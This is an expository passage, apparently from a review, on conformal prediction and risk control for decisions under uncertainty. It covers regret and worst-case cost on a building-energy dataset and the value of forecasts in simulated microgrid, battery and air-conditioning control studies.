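A smaller test with eight items shows how loose the limits from conventional sets can be. For each method, the researchers computed the highest regret its decision could have over its set, then checked how often the actual regret stayed within that limit. These are the results for α = 10%:

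| Set | Contained the true values | Regret stayed within the limit | Median limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret set | 91.2% | 92.6% | 1.4 |
| Box | 90.4% | 100% | 3.5 |
| Ball | 89.2% | 99.8% | 30.1 |
| Ellipse fitted to similar cases | 86.8% | 100% | 50.3 |

For values of α from 5% to 40%, the limits from the three conventional sets held in 99.2% to 100% of cases. These limits were so high that they almost always held even at α = 40%, when the sets contained the true values only 57% to 61% of the time.

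The shortcut certificate was zero in 30.8% of the eight-item cases, and in those cases the buyer could keep the forecast's choice without further calculation. It was zero in only 0.8% of the 20-item cases, where close alternatives are more common. The full calculation was still manageable because a corner solution affects the result only if its forecast cost is within η/2 of the best. The 20-item problems had an average of 1.16 million corner solutions, of which an average of 45 were within that range.

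Zhao and colleagues also used real records of solar installations at four electrical substations. The planner had a budget equivalent to two full upgrades, and each substation's predicted overload was its average overload over eight earlier months. Acting on that prediction meant fully upgrading two substations. Over 96 test months, using the regret set lowered average regret in the worst 5% of months by 33.7% and raised overall average regret by only 1.7%. But with the regret set, the planner gave each substation about half an upgrade every month, and an ordinary ball-shaped set led to almost the same results. Splitting the budget equally, without any set, would have worked about as well.

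### Conformal risk control

A limit that holds 90% of the time doesn't restrict how large the other 10% of losses can be. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, limits the average loss instead. It applies when a single setting makes decisions more or less cautious and more caution never increases the loss. If B is the largest possible loss, the method picks the least cautious setting for which

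n/(n + 1) × (average calibration loss) + B/(n + 1) ≤ target.

The second term counts the next case as having the largest possible loss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method is the same as split conformal prediction.

Suppose the canteen manager wants at most three pupils a day, on average, to go without a school lunch, and can cook extra lunches to achieve this. If no more than 50 pupils can go without on any one day and there are 99 calibration days, the second term is 0.5. The manager adds lunches until the average number of pupils going without on the calibration days falls to about 2.5. With only ten calibration days, the second term would be about 4.5, which already exceeds the limit of three, so no number of extra lunches could satisfy the formula.

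Regret fits this method less well. Extra lunches reduce shortages but increase waste, so regret can fall and then rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses like this, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to B whatever the target, because the method may pick a setting that looked good on the calibration data only by luck. They suggest replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this helps little if regret keeps rising with caution.

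More data can also limit how far the average loss exceeds the target. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves that this excess is at most the method's instability, meaning how much its results change when one case is added or removed. The general formula is loose, allowing an excess of about 7% of the largest possible loss with 1,000 independent calibration cases and ten possible settings. It also requires one setting with no loss, which for regret means an action with zero regret for every outcome, and such an action rarely exists.

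### Reading the curve of misses and regret

Zhou and Zhu take each set size as given and estimate the miss rate and average regret it leads to, so they don't have to search for a size that meets a target. If the size is fixed in advance, the estimate is valid whether regret rises or falls with caution. The estimate is the left side of the risk-control formula, with B equal to 1 for the miss rate and to the largest possible regret for average regret.

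The table shows this for the canteen, assuming 99 calibration days with the same pattern of errors as before, equally often above and below a forecast of 100. The manager makes the robust decision for each interval. Since the manager cooks at most 105 lunches and at least 60 pupils always come, regret is never more than $225.

| Prediction set | Miss rate in the data | Average regret in the data | Estimated miss rate | Estimated average regret |
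|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 to 115 | 10% | $44 | 10.9% | $46 |
| 95 to 105 | 60% | $40 | 60.4% | $42 |
| 100 only | 100% | $39 | 100% | $41 |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the trade-off curve, which is nearly flat here. Shrinking the interval from 85–115 to 95–105 saves about $4 a day but raises the miss rate by 50 percentage points, a poor exchange for a manager who relies on the cost limit. On a steep curve, a few extra misses would save a lot of money. An evaluator first removes any size that another size beats on both measures. To compare two models, the evaluator can draw a curve for each and check whether one is lower throughout.

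Each estimate is guaranteed to be at least as high as the true value on average over calibration sets, but a single estimate can still be too low. Zhou and Zhu give a margin that makes the limit hold with 95% probability. For the canteen's regret, this margin is $35, almost as much as the regret itself. With 10,000 calibration days, it would be about $3. The difference between two points on the curve has no guarantee because both points are upper limits, so the $4 saving is an ordinary estimate.

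Zhou and Zhu add a recalibration step for users who pick a size after seeing the curve. The user chooses using the curve from one half of the calibration data, and the reported miss rate and regret come from the other half. The proof also requires knowing the largest possible regret. In some experiments, they used the largest regret in the sample instead, which worked well but isn't covered by the proof.

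### Limiting losses on the worst days

A limit on the average loss isn't enough for someone who fears a few very bad days. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends risk control to conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases. This measure is the minimum of an expression over thresholds t, so any fixed t gives an upper bound. That bound never falls when the loss rises, so the risk-control formula can limit it. The user has to choose t on separate data.

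They tested this on a battery that buys and sells electricity according to a price forecast. The setting that controlled caution was the fraction of planned trades to carry out. Trading more increases profit on good days and losses on bad ones, so ordinary risk control doesn't apply. The tail version does, because it excludes profitable days when t is zero or higher.

The limit held, but tightening it lowered the battery's score (profit minus penalties for wear and lost flexibility). The score was 35.6 when the battery could lose up to 10 on average in the worst 10% of cases, and 8.6 when it could lose only up to 2.

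Yeh and colleagues then included the limit in the forecasting model's training. In each training step, they used half of a small batch of data to set the trading fraction and the other half to measure the resulting cost. After training, they calibrated again on fresh data. Training this way improved the battery's score by 7.2% to 22.6%, while training for low cost without the limit brought no improvement once they applied the limit. All the models met the limit, so an evaluator has to compare their average costs under the same limit.

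Guaranteeing a limit on what a model misses can cause many false alarms. In one test, a model marked growths in images of the gut, and the target was to miss at most 1% of the affected area. Ordinary risk control met this target partly by also marking up to 80% of the healthy area. Across three targets, training with the limit reduced these false alarms by 23% to 42% on average.

### Limits on cost without coverage

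A cost limit can hold even when the prediction set misses the outcome, as with set B in the two-plan example. *Conformal Robustness Control* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses prediction sets that give the lowest average limit while keeping the actual cost within the limit in 90% of cases. The sets may contain the actual outcome far less often than that.

Their illustration divides money between two investments using circular sets:

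| Requirement | Coverage | Loss stayed within the limit | Limit | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covers 90% of outcomes | 90% | 98% | 1.93 | 0.32 |
| Loss stays within the limit 90% of the time | 56% | 90% | 1.25 | 0.17 |

This is consistent with the proof by Kiyani and colleagues that a decision maker loses nothing by requiring coverage, because their proof allows sets of any shape, including the infinite set that gave the firm a limit of 10. Hu and colleagues prove that the two requirements lead to equally low limits when any shape is allowed. Dropping the coverage requirement helps when the set has to be a circle, an ellipse or a box, as it usually does in practice.

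They also tested the method on daily returns of US stocks from 2012 to 2020, choosing among 15 stocks at a time with α = 10%. With ellipses, standard conformal sets gave a limit of 6.3% on the daily loss, which held 99.9% of the time. The new method lowered the limit to 1.0%, and the loss stayed within it 90.8% of the time. The average daily gain rose only from 0.069% to 0.077%, so the main benefit was a more informative limit.

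The basic method meets its 90% target only approximately, though the error shrinks as the data grow. A second version holds out calibration data to give an exact guarantee. It tries each possible outcome for the new case, recalculates the set size as if that outcome had occurred, and keeps the outcomes whose cost would stay within the limit. It then makes the robust decision over the outcomes it kept.

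### What the guarantees leave out

Like coverage, these guarantees hold only on average over cases. When 30.8% of the buyer's cases had a zero certificate, the 90% guarantee would still have held if nearly a third of those certificates were wrong, as long as all the others were right. Someone who acts only on zero certificates needs to check how often those certificates fail.

These guarantees also average over calibration sets, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out for risk control. When Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on missed growths in gut images, the average miss rate over 1,000 random divisions of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The miss rate must therefore have exceeded 10% in many of the divisions.

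A limit can fail if conditions change after calibration. In the solar test, calibration ran from September to April and testing from May to December, so the guarantee would not apply if installations vary with the season. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends its guarantee to such changes by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. This requires knowing how much more common those cases have become.

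If the cost function is wrong, the limit is still valid, but for the wrong quantity. Suppose a bought-in meal costs the canteen $9, not $6, so that each missing lunch costs a net $7. Regret was then at most $60 on only seven of the ten calibration days, and the correct limit is $105. The manager can find this limit by recalculating the ten regrets from the same forecasts and attendance figures.

A missing action is harder to notice. Regret compares a decision only with the alternatives the evaluator listed. If the canteen could freeze surplus lunches and serve them the next day, but the evaluator didn't list that option, every calculated regret would leave out the money it could have saved.

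## One building-energy dataset ranked by volume, worst-case cost and regret

Chen and colleagues used eleven methods to build prediction sets for the same 768 building designs. Each method's sets contained the true outcome about 90% of the time, so coverage doesn't distinguish the methods. A different method ranked first on each of the other three measures, which were area, worst-case cost and regret. The paper first appeared in May 2026, and the figures here are from its November revision.

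### The buildings and the budget

The designs come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Energy Efficiency* (2012), a public dataset of simulated buildings. Its creators took 12 building shapes and varied features such as window area and the direction the building faces. Each design has eight features: compactness, surface area, wall area, roof area, height, orientation, window area and window distribution. The two outcomes are heating load and cooling load, the energy needed to keep the building warm and cool. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2013) presented the original forecasting tool as an aid for civil engineers and architects.

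The data don't include a decision, so Chen and colleagues added one. For each design, a planner divides one unit of budget between heating control and cooling control. If z₁ is the share for heating and z₂ the share for cooling, then

cost = z₁ × (heating load − 0.08) + z₂ × cooling load.

The 0.08 gives heating a slight advantage. The hindsight optimum is to put the whole budget on whichever term is lower, so the problem is again the firm's choice between two plans, except that the job can be split. Chen and colleagues state the loads in kilowatt-hours per square meter, but the costs they report are far too small for those units, so they presumably rescaled the loads.

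They repeated the earlier four-way split 80 times, each time using 160 designs to learn the shape of the sets and 144 to test the sets.

### What earlier work on these data measured

One of the methods they tested had already done well on the same buildings. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples*, introduced PCP, which builds a prediction set out of many small discs:

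1. Fit a model that can generate random possible outcomes for a case.
2. For each calibration case, generate a batch of outcomes and measure the distance from the true outcome to the nearest one.
3. Take the usual conformal quantile of these distances as the radius.
4. For a new case, generate another batch and draw a disc of that radius around each outcome. The prediction set is everything inside at least one disc.

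The discs can form separate clusters, which reduces the area they cover when the outcome is likely to fall in one of several places far apart. Wang and colleagues give the example of New York taxi trips, where a passenger may be heading for downtown Manhattan or an airport, but probably not for the streets in between.

Each of the ten runs on the energy data used 568 designs for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing. The reported measures were area and coverage, including an estimate of coverage for the hardest group of cases. PCP's prediction sets had an average area of 19.2, and a variant that drops the least likely samples reduced this to 14.1. Five other methods, which handled heating and cooling separately, had areas between 27.4 and 45.2. They covered 91% to 93% of outcomes, compared with 89% to 90% for the two versions of PCP. Their higher coverage explains some of the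 extra area, but the difference is too large for it to explain all of it. No decisions were made with the sets, so the results don't show whether the smaller ones would have saved money.

### Learning a polygon from the cost

Chen and colleagues' own method draws a polygon around the forecast. Write e for the pair of forecast errors, one for heating and one for cooling. The polygon contains every e that satisfies

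wₖ·e + bₖ ≤ r for k = 1, …, 4.

Each inequality keeps the errors on one side of a straight line. The vector wₖ sets the line's direction, bₖ shifts it, and r moves all four lines outward or inward together.

The 160 learning designs give 160 error points in the plane. For 90% coverage, at least 145 of them must lie inside the polygon, because 161 × 0.9 = 144.9. Each polygon that meets this requirement has a robust decision and a worst-case cost, and the method searches for the four lines that minimize this cost.

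An exact solver decides for each design whether the polygon must contain that design's error. It can leave out up to 15 designs, and it lowers the worst-case cost most by leaving out those that would raise it. A solver that minimized area would leave out the designs whose errors add the most area, which may be different designs.

Searching the yes-or-no choices takes much longer as the data grow. In a separate test, the exact solver averaged 0.1 seconds with 20 learning cases and 326 seconds with 600. The approximate method mentioned earlier, which replaces those choices with a smooth penalty, took about two seconds at every size.

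Once the shape is fixed, recalibration resets r using new designs. The same polygon then surrounds each test design's forecast, and the planner makes the robust decision over that polygon.

### Three different winners

The simplest sets compared are a disc and a box that allows the same error for both loads. A third method sets a separate width for each load, using 95% intervals so that both intervals contain the true loads at least 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues also trained a four-sided polygon to have the smallest area, and included a neural-network method by Yeh and colleagues that learns sets from actual decision costs.

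The last competitor, F-CROMS, picks from a list of candidates. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed the original method in *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization*. Its candidates are different prediction models, and it picks the one whose robust decisions had the lowest average actual cost on past data. It needs no separate data for recalibration because the selection is part of the conformal calculation. Chen and colleagues used a simplified version that picks the set with the lowest worst-case cost from 10 or 20 candidate sets bounded by randomly drawn lines.

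The table gives averages over the 80 runs, in order of area. Worst-case cost and regret are in tenths of a cost unit.

| Method | Coverage | Area | Worst-case cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 90.6% | 0.44 | 3.02 | 0.50 |
| Neural-network set | 90.6% | 0.74 | 3.60 | 0.44 |
| Smallest-area polygon | 90.6% | 0.77 | 4.09 | 0.71 |
| Box with separate widths | 91.0% | 0.81 | 2.79 | 0.47 |
| Plain box | 90.7% | 0.87 | 3.86 | 0.38 |
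| Disc | 90.5% | 0.88 | 3.39 | 0.76 |
| Decision-aware polygon | 90.0% | 1.15 | 2.36 | 0.56 |
| F-CROMS, 20 candidates | 90.7% | 2.93 | 2.66 | 0.64 |

PCP has by far the smallest sets, the decision-aware polygon has the lowest worst-case cost, and the plain box has the lowest regret. The two methods with the largest sets have the lowest worst-case costs. Without recalibration, the polygon's worst-case cost is slightly lower, at 2.31, but that version has no coverage guarantee.

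PCP's small area helps less than one might expect because it comes from leaving gaps between the discs. With a linear cost, the worst case depends only on the set's outer edge, so filling every gap would increase the area without changing the worst-case cost of any decision. The decision-aware polygon can be large for a similar reason. If the planner splits the budget evenly, for instance, an error that raises heating and lowers cooling by the same amount does not change the cost, so the polygon can extend far in that direction without raising the worst-case cost.

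Comparing the two learned polygons best isolates the effect of the training objective, since both have four sides and were recalibrated the same way. Training for low worst-case cost instead of small area lowered the worst-case cost from 4.09 to 2.36. But giving each load its own width, which requires no learning, lowered the plain box's worst-case cost from 3.86 to 2.79, which is 71% of the decision-aware polygon's improvement over the same box.

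### Why the plain box has the lowest regret

Suppose the plain box extends a distance r from the forecast in each direction. The worst-case cost of any division of the budget is then

forecast cost + z₁r + z₂r = forecast cost + r,

because z₁ and z₂ add up to 1. The margin is the same for every division, so it can't affect which one is best. With a plain box, the planner does exactly what the point forecast recommends, and the box's low regret is really the regret of acting on the point forecast. The size of the box makes no difference to it.

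The other sets add different margins to different decisions, so the planner may choose an option with a higher average cost but a lower worst-case cost. In the made-up example below, the forecast cost is 10 for heating and 9 for cooling, and both sets have the same coverage.

| | Square set | Long rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed error for heating | ±5 | ±3 |
| Allowed error for cooling | ±5 | ±10 |
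| Area | 100 | 120 |
| Worst-case cost of choosing heating | 15 | 13 |
| Worst-case cost of choosing cooling | 14 | 19 |
| Robust decision | Cooling | Heating |
| Average actual cost, if the forecasts are right on average | 9 | 10 |

The rectangle lowers the worst-case cost from 14 to 13 but raises the average actual cost from 9 to 10. It also has the larger area, so the three measures disagree in the same way as in the building data.

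A set can also raise regret by making the planner more likely to split the budget. For a disc, the margin is r√(z₁² + z₂²), which is lowest for an even split. The disc has the highest regret in the table, probably because it often leads the planner to put money into the more expensive option.

The choice between the polygon and the plain box depends on how much a lower worst-case cost is worth to the planner. Suppose the planner has to set aside the worst-case cost in advance, and doing so costs a fraction s of the amount set aside. The full cost is then the average actual cost plus s times the worst-case cost. By the figures in the table, the plain box is cheapest when s is below about 8%, the box with separate widths from there to about 21%, and the decision-aware polygon above that. PCP is never cheapest, because the box with separate widths has both a lower worst-case cost and lower regret.

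The regret figures also need to be compared with the regret of a fixed choice, a simpler baseline than any in the paper, to show whether the forecasts helped. A plain box with an area of 0.87 extends about 0.47 in each direction, or 4.7 in the table's units. Subtracting this from its worst-case cost of 3.86 gives an average forecast cost of about −0.8. If Chen and colleagues rescaled both loads to average zero, always spending everything on heating would also cost about −0.8 on average because of the built-in advantage. The forecasts may therefore have saved almost nothing compared with ignoring them. This estimate is rough, but the disc's results fit it, since an even split would cost 0.4 more than always choosing heating and the disc's regret is 0.38 higher than the plain box's.

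### How strong the evidence is

The decision-aware polygon's closest rival with a coverage guarantee is F-CROMS with 20 candidates, at 2.66 compared with 2.36. Across the 80 runs, the standard deviations were 1.10 and 1.09. If the runs were independent and the two methods' results unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be

√(1.10² + 1.09²) / √80 ≈ 0.17.

The lead of 0.30 is then about 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The leads over the box with separate widths and over PCP are about 2.5 and 3.8 standard errors, respectively.

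Both assumptions are wrong, and their errors go in opposite directions. All the methods used the same data splits, so a run with many high-load buildings in the test set raises every method's worst-case cost. If the loads had a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling, the average load of 144 randomly chosen designs would vary by roughly 0.7 in the table's units. That is a large part of the total spread, and pairing the runs would remove most of it. If the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.5, the lead over F-CROMS would be about 2.5 standard errors.

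All 80 runs reuse the same designs, which makes the calculated standard error too small. Addressing this requires other datasets. Chen and colleagues also report only a mean and a standard deviation for each method, so readers cannot calculate the paired differences. Publishing each method's result for each run would fix this.

The regret ranking is much clearer. The plain box's regret is 0.18 lower than the decision-aware polygon's, which is about 13 standard errors by the same calculation. Regret varies less between runs because subtracting the hindsight cost removes most of the effect of high-load buildings in the test group.

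The measures also favor different methods. The decision-aware polygon learned its shape by minimizing worst-case cost, so its first place on that measure mainly shows that the training worked on new designs. F-CROMS was at a disadvantage on regret because the simplified version tested here selected candidates by worst-case cost. The original selects by average actual cost, which ranks candidates in the same order as regret, so the simplified version's regret of 0.64 is weak evidence of how the original would have done.

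The dataset is also limited to 12 building shapes, with an average of 64 designs each. A random division puts variants of the same shapes in all four groups, so the test measures how well the methods handle new window layouts and orientations of familiar buildings. An evaluator could test the methods on unfamiliar buildings by keeping every design of a few shapes out of the first three groups.

### Three simulated decisions

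Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated data with two uncertain outcomes, using 300 cases to learn the shape and 300 to recalibrate, over 20 runs. They tried three cost functions. The linear one has the same form as in the building task. The quadratic one adds a penalty of 0.08(z₁ − z₂)² for uneven splits. The third is a newsvendor problem, in which the planner orders two goods before knowing the demand for them. Each unit of surplus costs 0.3 and each unit of shortage costs 0.7.

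Costs are again in tenths, with regret in parentheses.

| Method | Area | Linear | Quadratic | Newsvendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 1.13 | 1.48 (0.15) | 2.24 (0.16) | 8.97 (0.19) |
| Box with separate widths | 0.86 | 1.00 (0.27) | 1.76 (0.27) | 8.57 (0.18) |
| Disc | 1.05 | 1.78 (0.34) | 2.36 (0.33) | 7.95 (0.15) |
| Smallest-area polygon | 0.59 | 1.29 (0.49) | 1.94 (0.48) | 8.27 (0.21) |
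| PCP | 0.60 | 0.74 (0.44) | 1.38 (0.42) | 7.83 (0.21) |
| Decision-aware polygon | 0.72–0.78 | 0.54 (0.32) | 1.37 (0.33) | 7.83 (0.16) |

PCP does much better here than on the buildings. It matches the decision-aware polygon on the quadratic task. On the newsvendor task the two are equal to two decimal places, though Chen and colleagues report that PCP is slightly ahead. On the linear task the polygon leads by only about one standard error if the runs are treated as unpaired. But the polygon has lower regret on all three tasks.

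PCP and the smallest-area polygon have almost the same area, but PCP's worst-case cost on the linear task is 43% lower. Comparing only coverage and area would miss this difference.

The plain box has the lowest regret on the linear and quadratic tasks but not on the newsvendor task. This fits the explanation for the building data. The quadratic penalty doesn't depend on the outcomes, so the box still adds the same margin to every decision. In the newsvendor task, the margin depends on how much the planner orders, so the box no longer reproduces the point forecast's decision.

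A learned shape also has little to improve in the newsvendor task. The disc needs almost no computation and has the lowest regret, and its worst-case cost is only 1.5% above the best. Chen and colleagues found that adding sides to their polygon barely changed its coverage or worst-case cost. With more than two outcomes, they needed more sides to keep the worst-case cost stable.

### How far the task is from a real building decision

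Both the energy data and the decision are simulated. Under the cost formula, the planner does better by putting the budget where the load is lower. Someone with money for better heating or cooling controls would more likely spend it where the building uses more energy. The formula makes more sense if the two loads stand for the prices of two interchangeable services, but then the data no longer represent buildings in any useful way.

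The budget also has no effect on the loads. In a real building, spending money on heating control should reduce heating energy use, so a forecast would have to predict the load under each possible budget. The dataset contains only one heating load and one cooling load per design, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of spending. It also has no energy prices or comfort requirements, and because the loads were rescaled, a regret of 0.038 can't be converted into money or kilowatt-hours.

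Choosing the size of a building's heating and cooling equipment before construction would be closer to the data's original purpose. Equipment that is too small leaves people cold or hot, and equipment that is too large wastes money. Chen and colleagues' newsvendor cost already has this form, so an evaluator could adapt it to the same 768 designs, with separate penalties for undersizing and oversizing and no requirement that the heating and cooling sizes add up to 1. However, proper sizing would need the peak loads on the coldest and hottest days, and designs with the same annual total can have very different peaks.

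## Whether better uncertainty estimates lower the cost of running buildings and microgrids

In the comparison of 768 building designs, a planner divided a budget only once. People who run heating and cooling plant, batteries, solar panels and car chargers decide again every few minutes or hours. Each decision affects the next, because if they empty a battery at noon, they can't use it at six. How much a bad forecast costs depends on whether they can correct it later. Six studies from 2024 to 2026 tested forecasts in simulations of these operations. The improvements they report range from less than 1% to more than 40%, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers set up the task.

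### Planning again at every step

Model predictive control is a common way to run such equipment. Every 15 minutes, for example, the controller uses the latest forecast and a mathematical model of the battery or building to calculate the cheapest plan for the next 24 hours. It carries out only the first 15 minutes of that plan, measures the actual state of the equipment, and plans again. Replanning often corrects mistakes in the later part of a plan before they cost anything. The simplest controllers plan for a single forecast, while stochastic ones choose the plan with the lowest average cost across several scenarios.

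In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control of Charging Energy Hubs with Conformal Prediction*, Fernández-Zapico, Hofman and Salazar (2025) compared the two kinds of controller for a car-charging station with solar panels and a battery. They simulated 280 days of 2021, 70 from each season, using charging and solar data from California and electricity prices from the Netherlands. For the stochastic controller, they built conformal intervals with a 90% coverage target around the forecasts of charging demand, solar output and price. They then combined the low end, center and high end of each interval into 27 equally likely scenarios.

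The table shows the average daily cost, with the cost under perfect forecasts set to 100.

| Season | Point forecast | Scenarios | Coverage of the price intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 108.92 | 108.03 | 83% |
| Spring | 115.75 | 115.44 | 69% |
| Summer | 108.14 | 107.45 | 66% |
| Autumn | 114.16 | 113.26 | 22% |
| All | 112.28 | 111.49 | 60% |

The scenarios lowered the cost by 0.8 points, which is 0.7% of the cost with a point forecast. The saving did not rise and fall with coverage. It was 0.9 points in both autumn and winter, even though the intervals missed most of the prices in autumn, when rising gas prices disrupted the electricity market.

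The setup explains why the saving was so small. The station bought and sold electricity at the same price, and the model put no limit on its grid connection, so

cost = Σ price × (charging demand − solar output − power from the battery).

The battery plan changes only the last term, so which plan is cheapest depends on the price and not on the forecasts of charging demand and solar output. Because all 27 scenarios shared one battery plan, its average cost depended only on the average price across the scenarios. The price intervals extended equally far above and below their centers, so that average was simply the center, and the stochastic controller was in effect also planning with a point forecast.

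The center of each interval was a slightly different point forecast because it averaged several fitted models, while the other controller used a single model. The 0.8 points therefore probably came from a better average forecast and not from the uncertainty estimates. A second stochastic controller, which could plan different battery actions for different scenarios after the first step, had the same average cost. Fernández-Zapico and colleagues conclude that the point forecast performed acceptably.

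### When a shortage costs far more than a surplus

Uncertainty matters more when mistakes in one direction are expensive and the grid can't make up for them. Suppose a building is equally likely to need 10 or 20 kilowatt-hours this evening, and its grid connection can deliver only 12. The operator has to charge the battery beforehand. Each stored kilowatt-hour that goes unused costs €0.10 in losses and wear, and each kilowatt-hour of unmet demand costs €4.

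| Plan | Cost if the building needs 10 | Cost if it needs 20 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store 3, enough for the average need of 15 | €0.30 | €20.00 | €10.15 |
| Store 8, enough for a need of 20 | €0.80 | €0 | €0.40 |

A forecast of 15 is right on average but makes the evening 25 times as expensive. The formula that gave the canteen manager the 44th percentile of demand here gives 4/(4 + 0.10) ≈ 0.98, so the operator should prepare for the 98th percentile. If the connection could deliver 20 kilowatt-hours, the operator would need no storage, and knowing the range of outcomes would be worth nothing.

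The operator can also reach the better plan without an uncertainty estimate. A point forecast of 20 is too high on average, but it leads to the same plan as a forecast that lists both outcomes. Training a model to minimize decision cost can produce forecasts that are biased high in this way.

Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, tried this for a microgrid, a small local electricity network, at the Politecnico di Milano. It has solar panels, a battery and car charging that draws up to 25 kW. The solar data came from the site and the charging data from a workplace car park. Each simulated day had two steps:

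1. The day before, the operator fixes the battery's schedule for every quarter hour, using point forecasts of load and solar output.
2. On the day, the operator trades with the grid and, if there is still too little power, cuts off some of the load. This costs €4 per kilowatt-hour, about 17 times the average purchase price. The battery has to follow its schedule.

The researchers trained one pair of forecasting models, for load and solar output, to minimize squared error. They trained a second pair the same way, then trained it further to minimize operating cost. During this further training, the software solved both steps for each training day, calculated how a small change in the forecast would change the cost, and adjusted the models to reduce it. The researchers repeated the experiment with two limits on the grid connection and tested the models on 64 days.

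| Grid limit | Models trained for | Average load error | Total cost | Load cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kW | Accuracy | 1.945 kW | €1,886.66 | 20.4 kWh |
| 40 kW | Cost | 2.408 kW | €1,815.26 | 0 kWh |
| 18 kW | Accuracy | 1.945 kW | €2,859.49 | 279.4 kWh |
| 18 kW | Cost | 2.101 kW | €1,984.47 | 33.5 kWh |

Training on cost made the load forecasts less accurate but saved €71.40 (3.8%) with the larger connection and €875.02 (30.6%) with the smaller one. With perfect forecasts, the smaller connection would have added only €17, so forecast errors caused almost all of its extra expense.

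Avoiding load cuts accounts for more than the entire saving. At €4 per kilowatt-hour, the difference in load cuts is worth €81 in the first case and €983 in the second, so the less accurate forecasts raised other costs by about €10 and €108. With the larger connection, these forecasts were cheaper on only 37.5% of days, but they saved enough on the bad days to lower the total cost.

Another result shows that the benefit came from a safety margin. With the 18 kW limit and accuracy-trained solar forecasts, planning with the true load cost €2,426.08, while planning with the cost-trained load forecast cost €2,087.11. The cost-trained forecast did better because it overestimated the load, which left room in the schedule for errors in the solar forecast. Planning with the true load left no such room.

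An operator could add a margin more simply by raising the accurate load forecast by a fixed amount or by planning for several scenarios. Saleptsis and colleagues tested neither method, so their results show that planning without a margin is expensive, but not that training on cost is the best remedy.

The fixed battery schedule also makes errors unnecessarily expensive. Demand never exceeded 25 kW, so a 40 kW connection could always have met it without the battery. Every load cut with that connection must have happened while the battery was charging on schedule. An operator using model predictive control would stop charging, which would remove much of the 3.8% saving. With the 18 kW connection, some shortages would remain, because demand can exceed the limit.

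### When the safe action is almost always best

A large penalty for mistakes doesn't guarantee that forecasts will save money. In *Data-Driven Stochastic Optimal Control of Air-Conditioning Systems with Delayed Activation*, Bayer, Tempone and Wilkosz (2026) studied an industrial air-conditioning system that takes an hour to warm up. Running it costs $20 an hour, each switch on or off costs $5, and each hour without service when the building needs it costs $2,000. They assumed that the building needs service whenever the outdoor temperature is outside 18 to 25 degrees or the relative humidity is above 60%. They used outdoor weather as a proxy for indoor conditions, for which there were no forecasts.

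The researchers estimated the size and persistence of forecast errors from Berlin weather in 2021–2023 and tested the controller on data from 2024. Every six hours, the controller simulated 8,000 possible weather paths around the latest forecast, planned the next 12 hours and carried out the first six hours of the plan.

| Method | Average cost per day | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | $480 | – |
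| Controller with operational forecasts | $478 | 0.41% |
| Controller with forecasts constructed afterward from actual weather | $464 | 3.33% |

If the forecast predicts three mild hours, the operator can switch the system off for two and use the third to warm it up again. This saves $40 in running costs and adds $10 for switching, a net gain of $30. If the forecast is wrong and the building goes one hour without service, the loss is $2,000, so switching off is worthwhile only if the chance of that mistake is below 1.5%. Berlin's weather was also rarely within the required range, so the controller had few chances to save anything.

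The savings are relative to a system that never switches off, so they reflect the combined value of the forecast and the error model. Comparing against a controller that uses only the point forecast would show how much the error model contributes. The rise from 0.41% to 3.33% suggests that more accurate forecasts would help, but nobody could have had those forecasts at the time. Bayer and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't separate forecast errors from other sources of error, such as the approximations in the planning method.

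### What a load forecast is worth by itself

*Operational Value of Multi-Horizon Load Forecasts for Energy Management* (Atef, Alahakoon and colleagues, 2026) compares the same controller with and without forecasts of demand from one to 72 hours ahead. The simulated community of 1,000 households in Rockhampton, Australia, has solar panels, wind turbines, a battery and hydrogen storage. The controller used reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error which actions kept costs low rather than calculating a plan at each step.

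| Information for the controller | Annual saving, compared with no battery |
|---|---|
| No load forecast | A$2,439.86 |
| Load forecasts | A$2,765.83 |
| Perfect load information | A$3,054.94 |

The forecasts added A$325.97, or about 33 cents per household per year. This was 53% of the A$615.08 that perfect information would have added. There was little left to save because the solar panels could produce about 3.5 times as much energy as the households used, and grid purchases were only about 1.4% of annual demand.

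Even the 53% is uncertain, because the researchers trained each controller only once and reinforcement learning can give different results from one run to the next. Some of the forecasts were also very poor. Those made twelve hours ahead tended to be high when demand was low, and a constant forecast would have been more accurate. Grid purchases fell by 170 kilowatt-hours, worth at most A$78 at the year's highest price. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the timing of purchases or the use of the equipment, but Atef and colleagues don't report how much came from each.

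Since neither controller received an uncertainty estimate, the comparison measures only the value of point forecasts.

### Training prediction sets on decision cost

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2024) changed the uncertainty estimate itself in *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty*. In their main test, a battery operator forecasts the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices, then makes the decision with the lowest worst-case cost over a prediction set of those prices. The decision cost is what the operator pays for electricity minus what it earns from selling it, plus penalties for charging or discharging fast and for letting the battery stray from half full.

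Researchers usually train a model to describe prices well, set the size of its prediction sets, and only then make decisions with them. End-to-end training includes the decisions in the training. After some ordinary training to give the model a sensible start, each further step works as follows:

1. Split a small batch of training days in two.
2. Use one half to set the size of the prediction sets, as in split conformal prediction.
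3. For each day in the other half, make the robust decision over the set and compute its cost at the actual prices.
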